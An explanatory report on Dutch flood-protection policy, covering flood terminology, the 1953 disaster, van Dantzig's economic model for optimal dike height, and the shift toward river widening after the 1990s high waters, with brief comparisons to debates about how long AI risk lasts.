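# From flood prevention to living with water: Dutch flood policy as a model for permanent hazards, and its limits for AI risk

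## What flood policy protects against, and the terms it uses

Dutch flood policy is the body of laws, public works and emergency plans that protects the Netherlands against high water from the North Sea, the large lakes and the rivers Rhine and Meuse. For centuries it consisted mostly of dikes, embankments that keep river or sea water off low land. After near-floods in 1993 and 1995, the government also began to widen its rivers, and since 2017 it has set safety standards partly by the damage a flood would do in each place. Ralph Schielen, an adviser at Rijkswaterstaat, the agency for the country's main waterways, still regularly presents the widened rivers to delegations from around the world, according to the agency's *Living alongside rivers means living with water* (2026).

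### Low land at the mouth of foreign rivers

Just over half of the Netherlands can flood from large bodies of water, and about a quarter lies below sea level, according to *Stand van zaken op verschillende onderwerpen binnen het waterveiligheidsdomein* (2026), a letter to parliament from the infrastructure ministry (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat). People often confuse the two figures. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, wrote that 55% of the country lies below sea level, based on incorrect text from the Dutch environmental assessment agency, PBL. PBL's *Correction wording flood risks for the Netherlands in IPCC report* gives the correct figures as 55% at risk of flooding, made up of 26% below sea level and 29% that rivers can flood. The distinction matters for the history of the policy because the land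 along the Meuse and the Waal that nearly flooded in the mid-1990s lies well above sea level.

Without flood defences, about 60% of the Netherlands would flood regularly. About nine million people live in that area, which produces about 70% of the national product, according to *Flood risk management*, a summary from the Delta Programme, the national programme for flood protection and fresh water.

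TU Delft's course text *Flood Defences* points out that the Netherlands occupies the deltas of the Rhine, the Meuse and the Scheldt. All three rivers arrive from abroad, so the danger in the Netherlands depends partly on what happens upstream, where Dutch engineers have no authority. The Rhine enters from Germany at Lobith and then divides, with roughly two-thirds of its water going down the Waal. *Waterveiligheid Begrippen begrijpen* (2017), a Dutch guide to flood terms, gives the example of a dike breaking on the German Lower Rhine. The water could run through the valley of the Oude IJssel, past the town of Doetinchem, and into the IJssel, a Dutch branch of the Rhine, making a flood there more likely. A breach can also make flooding less likely downstream, because water that has left the river no longer presses on the dikes there.

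### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and risk

A hazard is the dangerous event itself. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* gives the standard definition for disaster specialists, which includes any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, damage or disruption, and so covers man-made dangers as well as natural ones. In January 1995 the hazard was the high flow of the Rhine, which reached about 12,000 cubic metres per second at Lobith. Officials could not guarantee that the dikes would hold, and some 250,000 people left their homes. The dikes held, so the hazard occurred without the flood that officials had feared behind the dikes.

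Exposure means the people and property in the water's path. The built-up area behind the dikes along the Dutch coast and the large rivers grew sixfold during the twentieth century, so the same breach would now reach far more people and property. Vulnerability means how badly a flood harms them. PBL's *Low probabilities* estimates that in Utrecht, a city of about 330,000 people, about a third of residents could shelter safely at home during a flood, and about 80% could find safe shelter if they also used flood-proof public buildings and offices nearby. Opening those buildings would reduce vulnerability and save lives without changing the hazard or the exposure.

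Flood risk is the yearly probability of a flood multiplied by the damage it would do. A flood that has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year and would cost €1 billion carries a risk of €1 million a year. A flood half as likely and twice as costly carries the same risk. *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017), a handbook from the Expertise Network for Flood Protection, a Dutch network of specialists, explains that this calculation assumes the government can spread the loss over all residents of the country. Where each household has to bear its own loss, the burden is often heavier than this average would indicate. The average also doesn't show how many people would die at once. Dutch standards therefore use two further measures: the chance that a person at a given spot dies in a flood, and the chance that a single disaster kills a large number of people.

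In Dutch policy, "flood" refers only to water that pours in uncontrollably from the sea, a river or a large lake. As a rule of thumb, specialists speak of a flood once the average depth in a neighbourhood reaches 20 centimetres, because experience shows that deaths and large-scale damage begin at roughly that depth. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat told parliament that flood safety is not the same as dry feet, and rainwater standing in the streets is a separate problem with its own rules.

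### Probabilities, design flows and rings of dikes

A place's flood probability is the chance that it floods in any one year. A probability of 1 in 1,000 per year means a 0.1% chance this year and, if nothing else changes, the same chance next year, even if the place floods this year.

The Expertise Network for Flood Protection treats a dike's probability of failure as a judgement that depends on what engineers know, not as a fixed property of the dike, like its height. It uses a new dam as an example. Once the reservoir has filled and the dam has held, engineers rightly think a breach is much less likely than before, although the dam itself has not changed.

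The design discharge is the river flow, in cubic metres per second, that the defences must be able to carry safely. The government's 2006 river-widening plan used 16,000 for the Rhine at Lobith, where the highest flow ever measured, in 1926, was about 12,850. Engineers estimate the design discharge by extrapolating far beyond the recorded flows, and the result is uncertain because the records cover perhaps a hundred years.

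A dike ring is an area enclosed by one continuous line of dikes, dunes or high ground. Ring 45, around the Gelderse Vallei in the centre of the Netherlands, has dikes on only two sides, along the Rhine in the south and a chain of lakes in the north. Natural ridges close it off to the east and west. Until 2017 each ring had a single legal standard, but the law now sets separate standards for shorter stretches of dike.

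### How small yearly chances add up

A small yearly probability can sound like safety, and over one year it is. Over a lifetime the sum looks different. If the probability of a flood in one year is p, the chance of a dry year is 1 − p. If each year is independent of the last, the chance of n dry years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one flood in that time is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The probability rises with the length of the period more than most people expect. In 1978 the government adopted a standard of 1 in 1,250 a year for the Rhine dikes. With that value for p, the formula gives 1 − 0.9992⁸⁰, or about 6%, over a life of 80 years.

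| Yearly probability | Chance of at least one flood in 80 years | In 500 years | In 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 55% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,250 | 6% | 33% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 5% | 39% |

The old Rhine standard was the chance that the river would exceed its design discharge. This is not quite the chance of a flood, because a dike may hold above that flow or fail below it. For instance, water seeping under a dike may carry soil away and hollow out the ground, which engineers call piping.

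The other caution is that the chance of at least one flood approaches 100% as n grows only if p does not keep shrinking. If the Dutch started at 1 in 1,250 and halved the yearly probability every fifty years for ever, the total chance of at least one flood would be about 8%. This is not a forecast, since each halving would need new work and money. In the calculations behind the current standards, though, the best course is also to make floods steadily less likely over the decades, because a growing population and economy leave more to protect.

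### A hazard that no project ends

In this report, a permanent hazard is one that no project can end. People must maintain, check and eventually replace whatever they build against it for as long as they live in the area. The flood risk can still rise or fall a great deal even though the hazard is permanent.

Melanie Schultz van Haegen, the responsible minister, wrote in her preface to the handbook of the Expertise Network for Flood Protection that "protection from flooding is never finished in a delta." Strengthening a dike lowers the probability of a flood at once. The probability then rises until the next round of work, because the ground subsides, the sea rises and river flows may grow, so a graph of it has a sawtooth shape. The land behind the dikes sinks by up to 4 millimetres a year, depending on the place, and the sea off the Dutch coast rose by about 20 centimetres in a century.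 *Waterveiligheid Begrippen begrijpen* gives two further reasons why the work continues: the country keeps getting richer, so it has more to lose, and specialists keep revising their views on how best to protect it.

Much of the resulting work is routine. Water authorities, the regional bodies that look after most of the dikes, mow the grass on them, fill cracks and control muskrats. Every twelve years they must assess whether each stretch still meets its standard. Dredgers add about 12 million cubic metres of sand to the coast each year to hold the shoreline in place. The largest structures are the storm surge barriers, movable gates that close off river mouths and sea inlets when the sea is high. They will reach the end of their service lives in the second half of this century, according to the latest edition of the national plan, the Nationaal Deltaprogramma's *Deltaprogramma 2027* (2026).

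The only way out is to leave. In earlier centuries the Dutch sometimes gave up flooded land to the sea, and some people now ask whether the most important economic activity should move to higher ground. Moving it would remove its exposure to flooding, though the high water would still come.

A hazard's permanence does not by itself favour any particular method of protection. Dutch water authorities date from the late Middle Ages, and for centuries they responded to the recurring threat of floods by building and repairing dikes. Dikes and widened rivers both need permanent upkeep. The claim that Dutch policy moved away from dikes because the Dutch came to accept the hazard as permanent needs evidence from the policy decisions themselves.

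The Dutch case also interests people who think about AI because of how long the danger lasts. Some of them expect an acute risk period, a limited time in which AI poses an exceptional danger before the danger falls to a low level, perhaps because developers have learned to build reliable systems or because defences have caught up. On that view, it makes sense to put nearly everything into getting through the period. Others think that powerful systems will remain in use, that the systems and their users will keep changing, and that somebody will have to manage the danger indefinitely. In the formula, the first group expects p to fall fast enough for the total to stay small. The second expects p never to fall below some floor, so that even a low yearly chance of disaster eventually becomes a near-certainty. The Dutch have long experience of a permanent danger, but they have been able to rebuild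 after their floods, and nobody can promise that for the worst outcomes of AI.

### Three meanings of "living with water"

People most often describe the newer Dutch policy as "living with water". The phrase covers at least three different things, and a country can do any one of them without the others.

One is river widening. Engineers move a dike back, dig a side channel or clear obstacles from the floodplain, so that the same flow passes at a lower level. Rijkswaterstaat used the phrase in the headline of its article on Schielen's work, which is largely about widening. One reason Schielen gives for preferring widening to ever-higher dikes is that the higher a dike is, the worse the consequences if it fails. Widening doesn't add shelters or evacuation routes for the towns behind the dikes. Its purpose is still to keep that land dry, so the Expertise Network for Flood Protection classes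 it as prevention, together with stronger dikes.

Living with water can also mean limiting the damage once water gets in, through the choice of building sites, shelters like those in Utrecht, and evacuation. A dike can serve this purpose too, so the usual contrast between dikes and living with water is not always clear. PBL compared a dike break in Southern Flevoland, a low-lying area of 430 square kilometres with about 200,000 inhabitants, with a flood in which water spilled over a dike strong enough to stay standing. The spill would flood about half the area, and the number of potential casualties would be around 95% lower than if the dike broke.

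The third meaning is accepting some floods, which places the greatest burden on the people who live in the area. For centuries the Dutch did this at the Beerse Overlaat, a spillway on the Meuse, where they let the low land near Beers flood at extreme high water to protect the country behind it. They ended the practice in 1942 by raising the dike. Early this century the government considered setting aside thinly populated areas as emergency overflows, but dropped the idea when research showed that they would lower the probability of floods elsewhere by less than it had hoped.

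Official language mixes the three. The 2026 edition of the national plan uses the heading "Leven met water" (living with water) and describes changing along with the water as the only option. In practice, that means adapting land use and knowing what to do in extreme weather, but also strengthening dikes throughout the country and reserving space along all large bodies of water to strengthen the dikes again later.

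## The 1953 flood and the calculation of the best dike height

### From spillways to containment

The Dutch also deliberately let rivers flood in places other than the Beerse Overlaat. Exciting History's *The Spijkse Overlaat* describes another spillway, an artificially lowered place in a dike that had drained surplus water from the Rhine since the eighteenth century. In the winter of 1941 it again flooded the Rijnstrangen polder (a polder is low land inside dikes). The people who ran these spillways expected high water to keep returning, and they had decided in advance whose fields it would flood.

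The practice lost favor after early 1926, when dikes along the main rivers broke in what were the country's last major river dike breaches. Rijkswaterstaat describes the response as containment, especially along the Meuse, where engineers straightened the river, raised its dikes and closed its spillways, including the Beerse Overlaat in 1942. High water still came down the Meuse as it had a century before, but engineers now wanted it to pass between higher dikes instead of over the fields near Beers.

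### The flood of 1 February 1953

Specialists knew long before 1953 that the coastal dikes were too low. *The development of the Dutch Flood safety strategy* (Voorendt, 2015) traces the warnings to 1920, when the national waterways agency found that the dikes in the south-west could not withstand a north-westerly storm at spring tide. Engineers still built dikes to the highest flood on record. In 1939 the engineer Pieter Wemelsfelder published an analysis of fifty years of high tides at Hook of Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam. It showed that much higher water levels were possible, and that the likelihood of a level fell steadily with its height. In 1946 the agency noted in a secret document that almost 60 kilometres of dike in the province of Zeeland fell short of requirements, in some places by 1.30 metres. Johan van Veen, Wemelsfelder's superior, had been warning of a disaster since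 the 1930s. He submitted a plan for the region to the ministry in the last days of January 1953, according to Canon van Nederland's *The great flood*.

A few days later, on the night of 31 January, a storm surge broke through the dikes. At Hook of Holland the sea reached 3.85 metres above NAP, the Dutch reference level, which is close to mean sea level. The previous record there, set in 1894, was 3.28 metres. The flood killed 1,835 people in the Netherlands, according to the final report (1962) of the Delta Committee, which the government set up to advise on the response. More than 72,000 people had to leave their homes, and a year later 5,565 had still not returned. The water destroyed more than 3,000 houses and damaged over 40,000, and 47,000 cattle were lost. *Safe Dike Heights at Minimal Costs* (Zwaneveld and Verweij, 2014) puts the economic damage at 10% of the country's gross domestic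 product.

The 1953 flood could have been far worse. The low land between Rotterdam, The Hague and Amsterdam, where about four million people lived, stayed dry. But the dikes along the Hollandse IJssel, a river on its southern side, began to break that night, and engineers barely prevented heavy flooding. The committee concluded that this central area needed better protection more urgently than any other part of the country, although the disaster had happened elsewhere.

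### Closing the sea-arms

The minister for transport and waterways, J. Algera, appointed the committee on 18 February 1953. In his opening speech he gave it a choice between raising more than 1,000 kilometres of dikes by a metre or more and damming the sea-arms, the wide tidal inlets between the islands of the south-west. Damming them would make the coastline exposed to the sea much shorter. He didn't mention spillways or land that might be allowed to flood.

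Within a year the committee had decided that the inlets had to be closed and that engineers could do it. Parliament turned its advice into the Delta Act of 1958, and the resulting dams and barriers became known as the Delta Works. The plan closed four of the six sea-arms and raised the dikes along the other two, which had to stay open for ships bound for Rotterdam and Antwerp. A storm surge barrier would protect the Hollandse IJssel. The dams would also provide more fresh water for farming, reduce salt in the soil and connect the islands by road, and the committee cited these benefits when it defended the cost.

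Closing an inlet takes different engineering from raising a dike, but both are meant to keep the sea out. For both, the committee had to say how high a sea the defences should withstand.

### Van Dantzig's model

The director of the Delft hydraulic laboratory asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam that question in October 1953. David van Dantzig, a mathematician there, had a provisional answer by December and published the full version in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956). He looked for the dike height that minimizes the combined cost of the dikes and the floods that still get past them.

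The first ingredient is the probability of a flood. By the "height" of a dike he means the sea level at which it may break, which can be lower than its top. Let p0 be the probability that the sea exceeds the present height in any one year, and let X be the number of metres added. Wemelsfelder's tide records fell close to a straight line on logarithmic paper, which means that every extra metre divides the probability by the same factor. With α as a measure of how steeply it falls, the yearly probability after the work is

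p0·e^(−αX).

Van Dantzig assumes that if the sea exceeds the new height, everything in the polder is lost. He calls the value of that loss V. It covers buildings, livestock and industry, as well as consequences such as moving the population and lost production. The expected loss in any year is then p0·e^(−αX)·V.

The country faces this loss every year, so he asks how much money it would have to set aside today to cover all future losses. A fund that earns interest at a rate δ can pay out δ times its value each year for ever, so to pay the expected yearly loss it must hold that loss divided by δ. At a rate of 2%, that is fifty times the yearly loss. Interest also makes distant floods count for less in the total. At 2%, a guilder of damage a hundred years from now counts for about 14 cents today.

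The works themselves cost a fixed sum I0 to start, plus k for each metre of height. The total is

C(X) = I0 + kX + p0·e^(−αX)·V/δ.

As X rises, the second term grows steadily, while the third shrinks quickly at first and then ever more slowly. The total is lowest where the last bit of height costs exactly as much as it saves in expected losses, that is, where

k = α·p0·e^(−αX)·V/δ.

Solving this for X gives the best heightening,

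X* = (1/α)·ln(α·p0·V/(k·δ)),

in which ln is the natural logarithm. Putting X* back into the expression for the probability gives the flood probability that remains,

p* = k·δ/(α·V).

The last formula no longer contains the present probability p0, so two polders with the same value and the same building costs should end up equally safe, however good or bad their dikes are now. The remaining probability is lower where a flood would do more damage and higher where dikes are more expensive.

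### The formula with his own numbers

Van Dantzig distrusted most of his inputs, so he gave each one the least favourable value he considered realistic. He used a present height of 4.25 metres with p0 = 0.0038, or about 1 in 260 per year, and α = 2.6 per metre. V was 10 billion guilders and k was 42 million guilders a metre. He set δ at 2%, the interest rate minus the rate at which the country was growing richer.

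With these values, α·p0·V is 98.8 million and k·δ is 0.84 million. Their ratio is about 118, whose natural logarithm is 4.77, and dividing by 2.6 gives X* = 1.83 metres. The dikes should therefore hold back a sea level of 6.08 metres, which leaves a flood probability of about 1 in 31,000 per year.

The answer is so strict because raising the dikes costs far less than the losses it prevents. With the dikes as they were, the expected loss was 38 million guilders a year, and covering it for ever would take a fund of 1.9 billion. Adding 1.83 metres costs 77 million plus the start-up cost, after which a fund of 16 million is enough. The saving is so large in this model because the cost of raising a dike grows in proportion to the added height, while the probability of a flood falls exponentially, halving with every extra 27 centimetres.

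The paper's figure is higher, 6.73 metres, partly because Van Dantzig doubled V to allow for human lives and other things he could not price, which adds the same 27 centimetres. Most of the rest of the difference comes from a longer version of the formula, in which the dikes slowly sink relative to the sea and are restored at fixed intervals. He thought taking the worst value for everything at once was too pessimistic and judged about 6 metres reasonable.

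He admitted that the doubling was arbitrary. On his figures for the damage and deaths of 1953, it implied a value of roughly a million guilders for each life lost, far more than he thought anyone would accept as a general norm. Yet any sum people would accept added almost nothing to the height, and he saw no sense in raising the dikes by an extra centimetre on account of human lives. He concluded that the responsible authorities, not scientists, should choose the factor. He was equally uneasy about the interest rate, because he could not see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on its level at one haphazard moment.

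### How the committee settled on 1 in 10,000

The Netherlands adopted a standard of 1 in 10,000 per year for its most populous coast. The Delta Committee reached this number by a different method from van Dantzig's and used the economic calculation as a check, so Zwaneveld and Verweij's statement that the number derives from his paper is only loosely true.

The committee began by asking how much higher the sea might have risen in 1953. The tide that morning was not especially high, and a higher one would have added 0.44 metres. Voorendt cites a later note that also adds 0.30 metres for a worse storm track, 0.21 for the peak of the storm coinciding with high tide and 0.20 for the North Sea sloshing in resonance. Adding the total of 1.15 metres to the 3.85 metres reached in 1953 gives 5 metres above NAP. The committee knew that the sea could rise even higher, because each factor could have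 been worse still.

Next the committee estimated how often the sea would exceed 5 metres. It had about a century of observations, with very few above 3 metres, so the answer depended on how it extrapolated beyond them. It settled on 1 in 10,000 per year. The Mathematical Centre called 5 metres for that probability "not entirely unacceptable", though on the low side. The estimate has held up well. A 2014 analysis reported by Voorendt, which used 150 years of data, puts the 1-in-10,000 level at 4.84 metres. The committee reckoned that the sea would reach the 1953 level about once every 300 years, so the new standard was some thirty times stricter than preparing for the same storm again.

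The economic calculation came last. TU Delft's *Economic Optimization Example* gives the values for South Holland, the province around Rotterdam and The Hague: a loss of 24.2 billion guilders, a rate of 1.5%, a cost of 40.1 million guilders per metre and an α of about 3. The formula gives a height of 5.83 metres and a remaining flood probability of about 1 in 125,000. This is four times as strict as the 1956 paper's result, mainly because the loss is more than twice as large.

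The committee did not adopt this figure. It argued that van Dantzig's level was a disaster level, at which the dikes break and everything behind them is lost. Its own 5 metres was a design level, which a sound dike should withstand with some strength to spare. It also refused to double V, because it thought the assumption of total loss already overstated the damage. Van Dantzig replied that the committee would one day regret such a low standard. Still, the committee concluded from the calculations that a design level of 4.5 metres or less could not be justified economically.

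Finally, the committee looked at whether the country could pay. Protecting the south-west would cost 2.0 to 2.2 billion guilders over 20 to 25 years. The cost in a typical year was about a tenth of the damage of 1953 and less than 0.5% of national expenditure. For the south-west and the north, where it judged that less was at stake, the committee accepted a probability about two and a half times as high, or 1 in 4,000.

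Engineers expected dikes to have spare strength and therefore to fail less often than the sea exceeded their design level. Later risk analyses showed that most Dutch dike rings were more likely to fail than the water was to exceed that level, because of piping and other weaknesses in the soil. According to TU Delft, river dikes built to the 1-in-1,250 standard often had a failure probability of around 1 in 100.

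### Permanence in the formula

The term V/δ in van Dantzig's total adds up losses over an endless future. He noted that the Netherlands had been sinking for about 9,000 years and would go on sinking for perhaps 5,000 more, and he planned for dikes that someone would have to restore for as long as people lived behind them. He also remarked that the words "flood prevention" in his title might mislead, since every dike height has some probability of being exceeded.

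In 1956, a principal adviser to the government treated the hazard as permanent and some flooding as unavoidable, and he advised building higher dikes. This counts against the idea that accepting the hazard as permanent moved Dutch policy away from dikes. It isn't decisive, because an endless sum is also the easiest to calculate, and a convenient assumption in a formula is weak evidence of what politicians believed. But the formula does show that treating the hazard as permanent favors higher dikes when the only choice is how high to build.

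Van Dantzig did not consider a hazard that ends. The following variant is new arithmetic on his formula and not a result from his paper. If the danger lasts only T years, the fund has to cover losses for that time alone, and 1/δ becomes

(1 − e^(−δT))/δ.

At 2% and ten years this factor is about 9, where the endless future gave 50. The best heightening falls by (1/α)·ln(1/(1 − e^(−δT))). With the same values as before:

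| How long the danger lasts | Factor in place of 1/δ | Best heightening | Remaining probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.1 | 1.18 m | 1 in 5,600 |
| 50 years | 31.6 | 1.66 m | 1 in 19,600 |
| 100 years | 43.2 | 1.78 m | 1 in 26,800 |
| For ever | 50 | 1.83 m | 1 in 31,000 |

The longer a danger lasts, the higher the dike it justifies, but this effect fades quickly. Going from ten years to fifty adds almost half a metre, while going from a century to eternity adds less than 6 centimetres. The latter difference is too small to matter in practice, since Zwaneveld and Verweij advise against considering steps of less than 20 centimetres because the strength of a dike is so uncertain. At an interest rate of 2%, a permanent danger therefore justifies practically the same dike as one that lasts a hundred years. At a lower rate, that period would be longer.

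A very brief danger may not justify raising the dikes at all. The South Holland figures include a start-up cost of 110 million guilders. If this cost is added to van Dantzig's values, raising the dikes is worthwhile only when the danger lasts longer than about four and a half years.

The same reasoning would apply to the disagreement about whether AI poses a short acute danger or an endless one, but only for losses from which a society recovers. Van Dantzig assumes that after a breach people repair the dikes within the year and the polder is worth as much as before. But he wrote that beyond some unknown point, a flood would leave too few resources to reclaim the land, and at the extreme the nation could no longer exist. He could say nothing more precise about this possibility, and his formula leaves it out.

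### What else the formula leaves out

In its simplest form, the model treats V as constant, although a growing economy has more to lose every year. Van Dantzig corrected for this by subtracting the growth rate from the interest rate, but he still looked for the one best heightening to make now, followed only by repairs, and didn't consider when the next generation should raise the dike again.

The start-up cost I0 does not affect X*, because it is the same for every height. It does affect whether to build at all, so TU Delft's *Economic Optimization* adds a separate check that the reduction in risk exceeds the total cost of the works. A high start-up cost also favours larger, less frequent works, with a wait of nearly a century in the case of a storm surge barrier.

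The model also assumes that a dike fails only when the sea rises above the critical level. It leaves out piping, and strong dikes that let some water over without breaking. It assumes that every breach causes the full loss V, wherever it occurs, but according to Zwaneveld and Verweij, the damage within a single dike ring can differ by a factor of 20 to 100 depending on where the dike gives way.

The omission that matters most for policy is that the formula treats V as fixed. A government can reduce flood damage through evacuation, shelters, inner dikes that stop the water from spreading, or building elsewhere, but in the formula it can choose only X. The committee's report has a short chapter on second lines of dikes and on limiting the danger of drowning, but its economic calculation compared only dike heights.

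The model can be used to estimate the value of measures that reduce flood damage. Suppose a measure halved the loss from 10 to 5 billion guilders. If the dikes stayed at their old height, this would save 950 million guilders in expected losses. If the government was going to raise the dikes to the best height anyway, the measure would save only about 11 million guilders, the cost of the 27 centimetres of dike no longer needed. As long as raising the dikes was that cheap, reducing the damage would save little more, whether the danger lasted fifty years or for ever.

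The result depends heavily on k, which van Dantzig lists as the cost of heightening the dikes. If each metre cost ten times as much, the best heightening would fall from 1.83 to 0.95 metres, the remaining flood probability would rise to about 1 in 3,100 per year, and halving the damage would be worth 112 million guilders.

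## Why raising dikes lost favour between the 1970s and 1996

In van Dantzig's formula, k is the cost of raising a dike by one metre. On the coast, most of that cost was earth, stone and labour. Along the Rhine and the Meuse, people had built houses on and against the dikes, and from about 1970 they began to count the loss of those houses and the surrounding landscape as part of the cost.

### The demolition at Brakel

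The river dikes came into the safety programme because the province of Gelderland asked the minister in January 1954 for safe design rules like those for the coast. Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat's *Toetsing uitgangspunten rivierdijkversterkingen* (1993), a review for the transport and water ministry, gives his October 1956 answer as a Rhine flow of 18,000 cubic metres per second at Lobith, which he believed the river had a 1 in 3,000 chance of exceeding each year.

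Little work was done on the river dikes at first, because the coastal works took most of the money. When the water authorities sped up around 1970, they made the dikes much wider as well as higher. In *Veertig jaar rivierdijkversterking en wat daarna komt*, a history of the national monuments service's part in the works, Jansen (1999) writes that a single plan could remove more than 40% of the buildings along a dike. Brakel, a village on the Waal, became the symbol of the programme. In about 1973 the builders demolished 140 houses there, including everything on the river side of the dike, and the monuments service managed to save only one.

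The new dike at Brakel also turned out to be too low. In 1984 engineers found that they had assumed the bed of the Waal was smoother than it was. A rougher bed slows the water, so the same flow reaches a higher level between the dikes. The correction raised the design water levels on the Waal and the Merwede by 0.4 to 0.9 metres, so Brakel and other stretches that the authorities had already raised needed raising again.

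### Two commissions that kept the dikes

The protests led the minister to appoint a commission under C. Becht in May 1975. In its report of March 1977, the commission recommended lowering the design discharge to 16,500 cubic metres per second, which corresponded to the standard of 1 in 1,250 per year that the government adopted in 1978. It also recommended more inventive designs, such as steel sheet piling, which allows a narrower dike. The commission considered reopening the old spillways and sending more water down other branches of the Rhine, but advised against both.

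The water authorities changed little in practice. Jansen writes that they had learned nothing, and Environmental History Resources reports that the next commission accused them of wasting sixteen years by avoiding any discussion of the damage. The higher water levels of 1984 brought the protesters back, better organised than before. Parliament still supported the works. In April 1991 it passed a motion to give them high priority, with deadlines in 2000 and 2004, while sparing nature and landscape as far as possible. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the following session, the Labour member Feenstra stressed that the motion made safety the starting point, since after a breach the water could stand metres deep.

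In August 1992 the minister appointed a second commission, under C. Boertien. The commission and its research team, from the Delft hydraulic laboratory and the American institute RAND, had five months. Of the 570 kilometres of river dike in the study area, 370 still needed work. *Policy analysis of river-dike improvement in the Netherlands*, by team members Breusers and Vis (1994), summarises the team's findings on whether a lower standard would save the landscape. Amounts are in millions of guilders. Damage is the present value of all expected future flood damage, and the last column is the sum of the two before it.

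| Standard per year | Dikes to improve | Landscape, nature and cultural values kept | Building cost | Flood damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,250 | 370 km | 75% | 870 | 1,400 | 2,270 |
| 1 in 500 | 320 km | 79% | 770 | 3,300 | 4,070 |
| 1 in 200 | 270 km | 84% | 640 | 7,600 | 8,240 |

Relaxing the standard to 1 in 500 would have saved 100 million guilders in building costs, added 1,900 million in expected damage and kept only four percentage points more of the landscape. The benefits would have been small because most of the dikes were too weak as well as too low, and weak dikes needed work under any of the three standards. On economic grounds alone, the best standard was about 1 in 10,000, far stricter than the existing 1 in 1,250, which the commission kept.

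Better design did much more to protect the landscape. The team looked at bottlenecks, places with something worth keeping on both sides of the dike. With up-to-date design methods and a lower design discharge, the works would cost 800 million guilders and keep 79% of the values. Solving half of the bottlenecks with special structures would raise the cost to 1,055 million and the share kept to 89%. Solving nearly all of them would cost 1,655 million and keep 98%. The commission chose the middle option, and the government adopted it. According to Jansen, the average loss of buildings after that was about 1%.

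The commission also accepted a new design discharge of 15,000 cubic metres per second, after the team compared several statistical curves for extreme flows on the Rhine. This lowered the design water level on the Waal by 45 centimetres. The team left out climate change because the climate models were too coarse and specialists did not agree on a scenario.

An engineer named Berveas objected to higher dikes on safety grounds rather than to protect the landscape. He argued that ice dams had caused most of the historical river floods. A higher dike lets the ice and the water behind it pile up higher, so the eventual breach is worse. The Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat replied that ice dams still formed about once in nine years but no longer led to floods, thanks to improved river channels, stronger dikes and warm cooling water from industry. Berveas thought it reckless to assume that no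 Siberian winter would come in the next 1,250 years.

The team considered lowering the water instead of raising the dikes. Neither Germany nor the Netherlands had enough room for storage basins. Spillways would achieve too little or do great damage to the land they flooded, and deepening the main channel was expensive for what it achieved. Only excavating the floodplains, the land between the river and its main dikes, looked promising, and even then long stretches of dike would need strengthening. So in January 1993 the government had a thorough study of river widening, in which the team rejected it as a substitute for dikes.

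### Plan Ooievaar

The idea of digging out the floodplains had come from people who wanted to restore nature. In 1985 the Eo Wijers foundation, which promotes regional planning, held a design competition for the Dutch river area. According to the review *Het plan "Ooievaar"*, the jury gave first prize on 13 May 1986 to a team of six, one a water engineer and four from the landscape department of the state forestry service. They had worked on the plan in their own time and named it after the stork, *ooievaar* in Dutch.

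Farmers had built low summer dikes to keep ordinary high water off their fields in the floodplains. The team proposed to cut through them wherever Rijkswaterstaat considered it safe. The river would then flood the land more often, depositing sand and clay in some places and scouring others, which would create the conditions for marsh, side channels and riverside forest. *Het Plan Ooievaar in Grote Lijnen*, an outline of the plan, requires that water, ice and sediment flow away freely and that ships be able to pass. The plan was not intended to lower flood levels. Many conservationists had doubts because they believed farming protected the river landscape, and they had to get used to the idea of forest in open floodplains.

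Nature and flood safety can also conflict in a floodplain. Trees slow the water and raise its level, and *Green shield*, an article in Wageningen University's magazine *Resource*, describes water authorities that regard them as a nuisance for that reason. A forested floodplain has to be dug deeper to carry the same flow. The plan was therefore useful to flood engineers because it combined excavation with new nature. By 1992 the Dutch branch of the World Wildlife Fund was promoting a similar plan called *Levende Rivieren* (living rivers).

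The idea reached the Boertien study through Hamhuis + Van Nieuwenhuijze + Sijmons, a firm on the research team named after three of the six winners of 1986. The study recommended new nature in the floodplains to solve local bottlenecks, and suggested that in the long run it could offset silting and perhaps the effects of climate change.

### The high waters of 1993 and 1995

In December 1993 the Meuse reached 3,120 cubic metres per second. Its valley in the province of Limburg had few dikes then, and the water entered villages such as Itteren and Borgharen. Thousands of people had to leave, and repairs cost more than 250 million guilders. At the end of January 1995 the Meuse rose again, to a lower peak that lasted longer and did more harm downstream. The Rhine was also high, and 250,000 people left the land behind its dikes. No river dike breached, though Schielen, the adviser at Rijkswaterstaat,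 recalls that it was "touch and go" at Ochten, on the Waal.

The Meuse flooded places that had no dikes. Along the Rhine the dikes held, but nobody had been sure they would, because the protests and commissions had delayed improvements that many of them still needed. At first the government took both experiences as reasons to build more dikes.

The government presented a Delta Plan for the major rivers on 13 February 1995, and parliament soon passed an emergency law that shortened the procedures. The water authorities were to strengthen the most dangerous stretches of dike in 1995 and 1996 and the rest before 2001. At *Symposium Hoogwater 1995*, an engineers' meeting held soon after the evacuation, the organisers welcomed the decision to strengthen the dikes and build new embankments as a vigorous response to what the evacuees had gone through. Jansen mentions an early fear that things would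 go wrong again, but writes that almost all the emergency plans respected landscape, nature and cultural history.

The effect of the shock is clearest on the Meuse. On 12 December 1994 a second commission under Boertien advised the government to deepen the riverbed, create some new natural areas, and build embankments only where other measures fell short. Seven weeks later the river flooded again. Under public pressure, the government built the embankments first, to a standard of 1 in 50 per year. It finished them in 1996 and 1997, so they could protect people within two winters, while the deepening took far longer.

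In 1996 the ministers responsible for water and for planning issued a policy line called *Ruimte voor de rivier* (room for the river). A late-1990s article on edie, an environmental news site, describes its rules as very strict for anything in the floodplain other than farming and recreation. A new building there takes space from the river and exposes its occupants to flooding. The article also mentions detailed maps of the floodplain, which mattered most along the undiked Meuse. The policy line set no comparable limit on building behind the dikes, where most people lived.

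### How two peaks raised the design discharge

The standard stayed at 1 in 1,250 per year after 1995, but the corresponding flow rose. Engineers estimate that flow by fitting a curve to the highest flow of each year and extending the curve to the required probability. New high peaks raise the top end of the curve, and extending it magnifies the change.

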